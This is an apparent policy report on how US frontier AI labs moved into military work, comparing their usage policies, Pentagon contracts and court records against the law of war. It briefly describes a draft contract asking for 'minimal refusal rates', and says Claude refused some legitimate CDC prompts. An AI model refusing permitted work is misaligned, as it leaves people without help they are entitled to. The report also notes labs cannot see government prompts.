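# Frontier AI Labs and Military Work: What They Changed and Who They Say Answers for the Law of War

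## How AI labs moved into military work, and whom the law of war binds

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main products are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can summarise documents, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. At the start of 2024, several of these companies were restricting or avoiding military use of their models. By 2026, labs were supplying the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

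International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict, including the choice of targets. Most of its rules address states and other parties to a conflict, and few deal with a supplier whose software does office work for one customer and sorts targets for another. This raises the question of who must ensure that an attack is lawful when a general-purpose model helps a military choose the target.

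The clearest public case so far is the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a program from the data-analytics contractor Palantir that combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Since late 2024 the system has incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders can ask it for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or radar stations, in order of strategic importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central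 Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Militaries had AI targeting tools well before this, as the British defence think tank RUSI notes in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, but the scale and pace of their use in Iran looked new.

On the first day of the campaign, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare says AI's role is unclear. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school, and the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In a strike prepared with an AI targeting system, one company trains the model, another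 builds it into targeting software, analysts maintain the maps, and officers approve the target.

### Three partnerships within a month

Three labs joined that chain in November and December 2024, when each announced a deal. OpenAI had already dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses that January, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, but Meta was the first of the three to announce a deal.

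On 4 November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, opened the company's Llama models to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. Llama is an open model, so others can download it and run it on their own machines. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named fourteen partners, among them Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. Oracle was building a tool to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which adapts models for government customers, was doing work closer to combat, tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta had to make an exception to its ban on military use, NDTV reported, and it extended the offer to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia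 and New Zealand.

Clegg's main argument was about China. Other countries were racing to build their own open models, and one open standard would probably spread around the world, as Linux and Android had. Clegg thought the United States and other democracies would be better off if that standard was American.

Three days later Anthropic and Palantir announced, together with Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing arm), that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform. According to a news report, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, the platform ran in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. The companies promised faster processing of large amounts of data, better detection of patterns and trends, easier document review, and help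 for officials who must decide in "time-sensitive situations". They gave efficiency, better intelligence analysis and "responsible AI" as their reasons, and wrote nothing about China, weapons or the law of war. Their closest reference to responsibility was a phrase about officials "preserving their decision-making authorities". In July 2025, when it announced its own contract with the Department of Defense, Anthropic described Claude as part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through partners like Palantir.

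OpenAI partnered with Anduril on a narrower task. On 4 December Anduril (2024) announced that the two companies would improve the ability of US and allied forces to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", chiefly drones. OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's data about drone threats and would then condense urgent information for operators, who already used Anduril's Lattice software. The companies disclosed no financial terms. Defense One, a news outlet on military affairs, suggested in *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses* (2024) that the deal might be connected to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for organising battlefield data. Of the three partnerships, this one appeared closest to the use of force, since an operator may fire based on a threat assessment. However, the Palantir deal, which was described as involving document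 review, was the one that put a lab's model into the targeting system of the Iran campaign.

### Motives and objections

The public case for two of the deals was competition with China and support for democracies. In its release, Anduril warned of "adversaries who don't share our commitment to freedom and democracy", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values".

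Military work also offered revenue. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors a week before Clegg's post that Meta was working to get Llama adopted across the US government, as Engadget noted in *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, had described OpenAI's search for defence customers in October. The Daily Upside, in *AI Startup Anthropic to Partner with Palantir, AWS*, called defence a potential goldmine that carried a risk of social backlash. It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, because either a sincere fear of Chinese AI or a desire for Pentagon revenue would lead a company to sign the same agreement.

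Commercial considerations help explain the form of the deals. Companies that already know the government's complicated contracting rules have an advantage, as Axios observed in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), and Palantir and Anduril knew them well. But a lab that sells through a contractor is one step further removed from the people who use its model. Meta is probably even further removed, since an agency can run Llama on its own computers.

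Staff had objected to such work before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven Smart System descends, and Google gave up the contract. In 2024 roughly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with defence organisations. OpenAI employees objected on the day of the Anduril announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarised internal messages that The Washington Post had seen. Employees doubted that OpenAI could confine the technology to defence against drones, and asked what would stop its use against crewed aircraft. Anduril's release gives this worry some support, since it lists "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats. Other employees supported the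 deal.

OpenAI's executives replied that the work was purely defensive, and that democratic governments needed the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. The executives' argument about democracies concerned who should have the technology, but the employees were mostly asking what would keep its use within the announced limits. A promise of defensive use is enough for that only if someone can enforce it.

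Outside critics raised the same issue. Futurism wrote that the Palantir deal was at odds with Anthropic's image as the safety-first lab. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, had told The Intercept in January that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. On that view, doing document review rather than targeting does little to separate a lab from weapons.

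Shortly before the deals, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) made a different argument in *Mind the Gap*, that military AI should be kept entirely separate from commercial models for security reasons. They argued that policymakers had focused on whether AI models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected what militaries actually use AI for: intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Developers train commercial models on personal information from the web and data brokers, and cannot or will not remove it. That information can help a military or its adversary find and track people, and an attacker can extract some of it by querying the model. Their main examples of civilian harm are Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems in Gaza, which they acknowledge are not general-purpose models, so part of their argument rests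 on analogy. The point about personal data holds without the analogy, and none of the three announcements addressed it.

### What the law requires, and of whom

IHL consists of treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. Three principles govern attacks. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The principle of precautions requires a force to take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. The British Red Cross sets out this last rule in *International humanitarian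 law*.

All three apply to a machine-made target list. Someone has to check that a radar station on the list is still a radar station, estimate who is near it, and choose a time and a munition that spare them. If Central Command's preliminary assessment of Minab is right, the failure was in the first of these steps. A mistaken strike is not automatically a violation; whether it is one depends largely on what the attackers knew and what checks were feasible. Using software changes none of these duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this law, states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that IHL covers every means and method of warfare, including AI, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

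According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on the conflict in the Middle East, the principles bind states, non-state armed groups, and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC and two national Red Cross societies describe a somewhat wider group of individuals in *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024). They write that IHL directly binds anyone whose activities have a sufficient connection to an armed conflict, and that this can include a company's personnel, depending on what they do. States must ensure that businesses under their authority respect the law.

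*Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), holds that IHL applies primarily to states and that the obligation to respect it ultimately rests with them. Whether a company as such has duties of its own is a harder question. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo explain in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) why AI has revived it. Many AI products need monitoring and updates from the supplier while the military is using them, and some militaries will depend on the supplier's advice to operate them at all, so a company can stay involved during a war after it has delivered its product.

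States party to Additional Protocol I must also determine, under Article 36, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances before they use it. Bruun and Goussac list legal reviews, independent testing and contract terms that require disclosure as ways a government can test a supplier's assurances for itself. A general-purpose model is awkward to review, though, because it has no single intended use and its developer may replace it with a newer version within months. Bruun and Goussac also warn that good design cannot guarantee compliance, since a system with built-in red lines may still contribute to a violation if people use it in conditions it was not designed for.

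The United States has ratified the four Geneva Conventions but not Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks. It signed the protocol that year but decided in 1986 not to ratify it, partly out of concern that the treaty would give some non-state groups the combatant privileges of regular armed forces (American Branch of the International Law Association, 2016). Even so, all states widely apply the protocol's protections for civilians against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks as customary law, according to an earlier paper by the American Branch of the International Law Association (2015), and custom binds every party to a conflict whatever treaties it has joined. Experts dispute the scope of some definitions. So when a supplier agrees that the US military may do whatever is "lawful", the term includes the core principles, but as the United States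 interprets them.

### Three ways to frame responsibility

A lab can leave legal compliance to the customer. Clegg did so in the Llama announcement, writing that "it is the responsibility of countries" using AI for national security to deploy it in accordance with international law. A contract can do the same with an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits. Semafor reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for such terms, which meant the company could impose no moral or technical restrictions of its own. A reasonable case for this approach is that the state carries the legal obligation, employs the military lawyers and sees intelligence that the lab usually doesn't. But the customer then judges its own conduct, and the lab has no contractual ground for objecting to a use the customer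 considers lawful.

A lab can also set its own limits for reasons other than the law of war. Semafor reported that Anthropic's leaders worried the military might use models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives. Scientific American describes the company's two red lines as no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. It quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as supporting national defence except in ways that would make the United States "more like our autocratic adversaries". Such limits can rule out things that the law allows and fail to rule out things that it forbids. For example, neither red line rules out a strike that an officer approves and that kills far too many civilians for the advantage gained.

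A lab can also name international law as a limit in its terms, so that an unlawful strike would breach the terms as well. The ICRC lists a public commitment to respect IHL first among its examples of good practice for businesses. This commitment would be hard for a software company to keep, because it would need people who know the law and some way to learn what its customers do on classified networks. Few companies seem to have started. Bruun and Goussac found references to IHL largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of military AI suppliers, including Anthropic, Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The companies they name do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

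## What the labs' published rules say about the law of war

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models and binds those customers by contract. Companies also publish principles, which describe how they intend to behave and bind a customer only if a contract includes them. For the law of war, four things matter in both kinds of text: whether the company mentions IHL or international law, whether the rules cover government customers, who decides if a use complies, and what happens after a breach.

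OpenAI has made the most explicit commitment on IHL of the five companies, though only since July 2026. Google has referred to international law since 2018, but it later moved the reference from a list of prohibitions to a statement of aims. Anthropic, Meta and xAI restrict weapons or violence in their usage rules but don't name IHL.

### OpenAI: from a ban on warfare to approval case by case

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It then replaced this rule with an instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". The new policy still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer listed "military and warfare". Neither version mentioned international humanitarian law. A company that refuses all military work has no reason to distinguish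 lawful attacks from unlawful ones, but the distinction mattered once OpenAI removed the ban.

OpenAI gave two explanations. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to allow "these discussions". The second explanation seems closer to the real reason, because OpenAI could have made the policy readable without deleting those three words.

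Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law", and noted that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. A rule based on legality therefore allows lawful military operations that a ban on warfare would exclude. It is less clear how much protection the old ban provided, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

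Two summaries of the rewrite left out the change to the military wording. OpenAI's changelog for that day mentions clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance". Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, and described three new lists of prohibitions.

On 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) published four values for its national security work: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. It said its product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against those values and the usage policy. The company repeatedly mentioned human rights but never IHL. It wanted government uses to be "subject to oversight", but named no overseer or penalty. The future uses it suggested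 were mild, including logistics, translation, and studying and mitigating civilian harm. Six weeks later, it partnered with Anduril on drone defence.

By October 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* also prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". A military customer needed OpenAI's permission, but outsiders could not tell from the rule what OpenAI would permit.

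### War crimes and targeting in OpenAI's Principles

OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 8 July 2026, when it published its Principles for National Security Partnerships. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the drafting process, and the company held listening sessions with staff. The Principles apply to existing work with the Department of Defense and to future partnerships.

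OpenAI undertakes not to support anyone's use of its models to help commit war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity or "other gross violations of human rights or international humanitarian law" (IHL). This is a real limit and names the relevant body of law, but the word "gross" narrows it. War crimes are serious violations for which individuals bear criminal responsibility, and many breaches of IHL are not war crimes. For example, an officer who carelessly skips a feasible check on a target may breach the rule on precautions without committing a war crime.

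OpenAI also refuses to support the use of AI to "evade legal constraints". Evasion suggests an attempt to get around the law, though a generous reader could fit lesser breaches under the phrase. The Minab school strike would hardly count as evasion if poor maps and inadequate supervision caused it.

The Principles divide the job of judging compliance. OpenAI decides which partners and uses to support, through a set process in which decisions are meant to accumulate like "case law". Once a government is using the models, OpenAI gives itself a much smaller role, describing itself as unelected and "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". It writes that decisions about hard tradeoffs, including the use of force, "belong to" governments, as long as they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law.

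A good argument for this modesty is that a private company able to veto individual military operations would hold a power that no voter gave it. But oversight bodies may lack the access or technical knowledge to check those operations instead. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It writes that it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", and that high-risk deployments may need audit logs or software that detects misuse. In August 2026 it followed up with *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative to give public oversight bodies expertise and tools. Still, parliamentary committees and inspectors general generally examine operations after the fact, and a targeting error can kill people within minutes.

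OpenAI's rules on targeting are permissive, with conditions. The Principles allow both offensive and defensive operations, because OpenAI considers that the same capability can serve either, depending on its purpose and context. This is broader than its position in December 2024, when executives reassured staff that the Anduril work was purely defensive. Targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should consider what the system contributes, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively.

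OpenAI's limit on autonomy depends on the phrase "appropriate human judgment". OpenAI writes that this requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment: the type of target, how long and over what area the system may operate, and any other constraints. It does not require a human decision on every action a system takes. OpenAI rules out systems that identify, select and engage targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters".

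Suppose an officer orders a drone to attack any radar of a specified type within a defined stretch of desert for one hour, and no person approves the individual strikes. The Principles seem to allow this. OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense, as OpenAI describes it, has a red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", which sounds stricter. OpenAI calls the contract and the Principles consistent, and they can be if the contract forbids more than the Principles do. But OpenAI could then give a future customer looser terms without changing the Principles.

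The passage on meaningful review is stronger. OpenAI warns that people may defer to a system's output, lack the time to assess it, or be unable to understand it, and it commits to considering whether a person in the loop can exercise real judgment. The Iran campaign averaged more than 340 targets a day in its first 38 days. At that pace, an officer's approval could easily become a formality, and a company that took this passage seriously would have to ask how many minutes officers spent reviewing each target.

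OpenAI's Principles are vague about how it would respond to a breach. "Sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner may lead OpenAI to narrow, suspend or end the partnership, but it does not commit to any particular response to a single unlawful strike, however grave.

OpenAI then tied the Principles to its binding rules, the *Usage policies* (2026), which it published on 21 October and which took effect on 20 November. These ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, and extend the approval requirement to law enforcement. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception for a particular use and set of conditions. Even then, the customer must comply with the Principles' requirements on human judgment and their prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal obligations. The usage policy does not mention IHL, but it incorporates the war crimes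 commitment by reference, because that commitment is part of the Principles' prohibition on evading legal obligations. Users who break the rules can lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal.

### OpenAI's reply to Amnesty International

Two months before it published the Principles, OpenAI told Amnesty International that its ban on illegal activity already covered war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. The letter, dated 12 May 2026, replied to Amnesty's questions about OpenAI's policies on generative AI in military contexts (OpenAI, 2026).

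This is legally reasonable, because war crimes are crimes under US law as well as international law, so a general ban on illegal use should cover them. But a general ban doesn't specify whose interpretation of the law counts, or show whether the company has considered proportionality or precautions. OpenAI wrote war crimes and IHL into the Principles that July, which suggests that it, too, saw some value in naming them.

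The letter is also more concrete than the Principles about what happens when something goes wrong. OpenAI told Amnesty that staff embedded with the Department of Defense would help identify emerging risks, and that technical guardrails would refuse, limit or redirect prohibited requests. If OpenAI found noncompliant activity, it would "work with the Department to remediate". This cooperation may well fix a faulty workflow, but it would be less useful in a dispute over whether a strike was lawful, because the Department would be both the customer accused of the breach and OpenAI's partner in correcting it.

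### Anthropic: a strict public policy with an exception for governments

Anthropic's public rules on weapons are stricter than OpenAI's Principles. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June of that year, prohibited customers from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons and other systems designed to harm people. A separate clause on tracking people prohibited "battlefield management applications". The version in force from September 2025, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), also prohibited weaponisation and the processes for delivering weapons.

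Anthropic published its current *Usage Policy* on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The weapons section prohibits users from developing or running software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from putting weapons on drones. The policy still prohibits battlefield management. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

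None of this refers to IHL. The closest rule is a ban on violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", which ends a list about drugs, human trafficking and intellectual property. That ban could cover war crimes by the same reasoning OpenAI used with Amnesty, but Anthropic seems to have written both it and the rules on human review with ordinary customers in mind. A qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before it is used to decide someone's loan, tenancy or job application, and the same applies to decisions in eight other areas. The published policy has no equivalent rule for military strikes because it already prohibits weapons work.

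Read by itself, Anthropic's policy seems to forbid the target identification for which US Central Command reportedly used Claude in Iran. The likely explanation is an exception that has been in the policy since at least June 2024. It allows Anthropic, in contracts with certain governments, to tailor the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and other safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm.

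The first exceptions, set out in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, were narrow. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as analysis to combat human trafficking, expose covert influence campaigns, or warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. All other restrictions remained, including the one on designing or using weapons, and the exceptions covered only models that Anthropic had placed at AI Safety Level 2, a lower risk level.

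The exceptions to the public rules appear to have grown a good deal since then. When Anthropic described its dispute with the Department of Defense in February 2026, it named only two limits on what the military could do, one on surveillance and one on autonomous weapons. If the public ban on weapons software had still applied to the Department, there would have been many more than two.

Anthropic decides both whether to relax the rules and whether a customer has broken them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the company used to penalize only violations it had learned of, but can now act if it suspects one. It can warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. On paper, this is the firmest enforcement clause of the five, though a government contract may replace it.

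### Google, Meta and xAI

Google wrote its AI Principles in June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for technologies whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It said it would still work with militaries in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The pledge applied to Google's own choice of work, so Google alone judged whether it was keeping the pledge, and it stated no penalty for breaking it.

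On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Critics rightly described the revision as the end of Google's weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. The revised text still mentions international law, and commits Google to human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms that align its work with the principles of that law. This turns a prohibition into an aim, which Google can pursue while building a weapon, since weapons can be lawful.

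Meta kept its public ban on military use after it began supplying militaries. The acceptable use policy for Llama, including the 2025 version for Llama 4, prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It cites US laws on arms exports and on chemical and biological weapons, and does not mention IHL. Clegg's announcement exempted US and some allied agencies. For those users, it replaced the ban with a statement that countries are responsible for deploying AI lawfully. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks its terms, which obliges the user to delete the model. But it cannot switch off a copy that an agency runs on its own computers, and it would probably never learn of the breach.

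xAI has the thinnest rules. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 tells users to comply with the law and not to critically harm human life, and it prohibits the development of biological and chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It has no clause on military customers, conventional weapons or IHL. A ban on critically harming human life would exclude almost any combat use if xAI applied it literally to an army, so either the company never meant it for such customers or it expected to agree other terms with them.

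The table compares the five. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI describe texts from 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company and text | Names IHL or international law? | Covers government customers? | Who judges compliance? | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Principles (July 2026) and usage policy (November 2026) | Yes: war crimes and gross violations of IHL | Yes, after OpenAI's approval | OpenAI when it approves a use; mainly public oversight bodies afterwards | Loss of access; for sustained problems, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership |
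| Anthropic: usage policy (November 2026) | No | Yes, unless a contract changes the rules | Anthropic | Warning, limits, suspension or termination, on suspicion alone |
| Google: AI Principles (February 2025) | International law, as an aim; not IHL by name | Indirectly: they guide Google's own work | Google | None |
| Meta: Llama 4 acceptable use policy (2025) | No | Bans military use, with a separate exemption for US and some allied agencies | Meta on paper; in practice, often the agency | Termination of the licence |
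| xAI: acceptable use policy (January 2025) | No | No specific rule | xAI | Suspension or termination of access |

### How a policy can change or give way

A company can rewrite any of these texts when it likes. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, and Anthropic's current policy is, by Rijo's count, its fifth version since September 2023. Some revisions tighten the rules, as when Anthropic named targeting software. But OpenAI removed "military and warfare" and Google removed its weapons pledge without the consent of any customer, employee or regulator. OpenAI also reserves the right to change the Principles. Subject to legal and security obligations, it plans to share internally the precedents that will give them meaning. Outsiders may therefore never learn how OpenAI has applied its rule against facilitating war crimes.

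For a military customer, the contract usually matters more than the public policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both allow for exceptions, and Meta announced an exception to its own. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Department of Defense would deal only with companies that accept "any lawful use". OpenAI's contract that month allowed the Department to use its system for "all lawful purposes", alongside the company's red lines. When it announced the contract, OpenAI criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies as their safeguard in national security work.

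## What the contracts and court records show

On 14 July 2025 the Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of the five labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and ordinary administration. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Initial spending was far below the ceilings. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put the Department's opening commitment to OpenAI at $1.9 million.

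The public knew little about the contract terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, although the government redacted much of the text.

### Joint work between the labs and the military

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to exchange information with the Department. The labs could receive test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of upcoming models and join simulated crisis exercises. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

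Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts support her claim of close collaboration, since they mention refining models for intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. They don't show that any lab's employee worked on a particular strike, but they suggest that labs do more than hand over a finished product and leave the rest to the state.

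The Department wanted the labs' risk forecasts because the labs know best what their next models will do. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety researcher who criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, saw a conflict of interest in relying on companies to report the risks of their own products. Her objection seems right if the forecasts replace independent testing, but less so if they only add to it.

An amendment dated 27 February 2026 deepened OpenAI's involvement. It covers classified networks and provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may include one.

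Developers train models to refuse some requests, which lets a company enforce its rules through the model itself. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final contract did not include it.

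A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. The Pentagon and OpenAI now say the files were drafts released by mistake.

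Biddle gives reasons to doubt OpenAI's account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the released documents was marked as a draft, and on 6 February both parties signed a paper indicating that OpenAI accepted version P00003. But they may have signed a later text with the same number, which would fit OpenAI's account. In either case, the Department asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

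Such a request can have an innocent reason. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Refusals would also be a weak way to enforce IHL, because a request to rank radar stations looks much the same whether or not one of them is next to a school.

### Anthropic's two limits

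The fullest account of Anthropic's terms is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. It confirms that Anthropic had relaxed its public rules for the Department. By January 2026, the Department's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That version had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

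In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

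If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier from them. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The California court later noted that the two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

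Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of the models and was not "second-guessing" the Department's operational expertise. The company also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

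None of these reasons depends on IHL. Anthropic presented unreliability as a technical limit of its product, although it also matters legally, because a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians can't comply with the principle of distinction. If a later Claude became reliable enough, this objection would no longer apply, even if commanders used it for disproportionate attacks. The surveillance limit protects Americans, who are rarely the civilians at risk in a US air campaign.

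Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring tool in the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. These facts helped Anthropic in court by undercutting the claim that it might sabotage Claude during a war, but they also mean that it could not have discovered a breach itself. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know.

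One of Michael's stated grounds for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to one of its limits, which would be a serious burden during an operation. A lab that can't see how the military uses its model has to ask someone to find out, but this dispute gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

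### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand, as Fortune (2026) reported. The next day the company published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The first sentence lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established ...". The published text does not mention IHL, the law of war or the Geneva Conventions. The clause covers IHL only through "applicable law", and so as the United States interprets it. Operational requirements differ from applicable law because the Department sets them itself.

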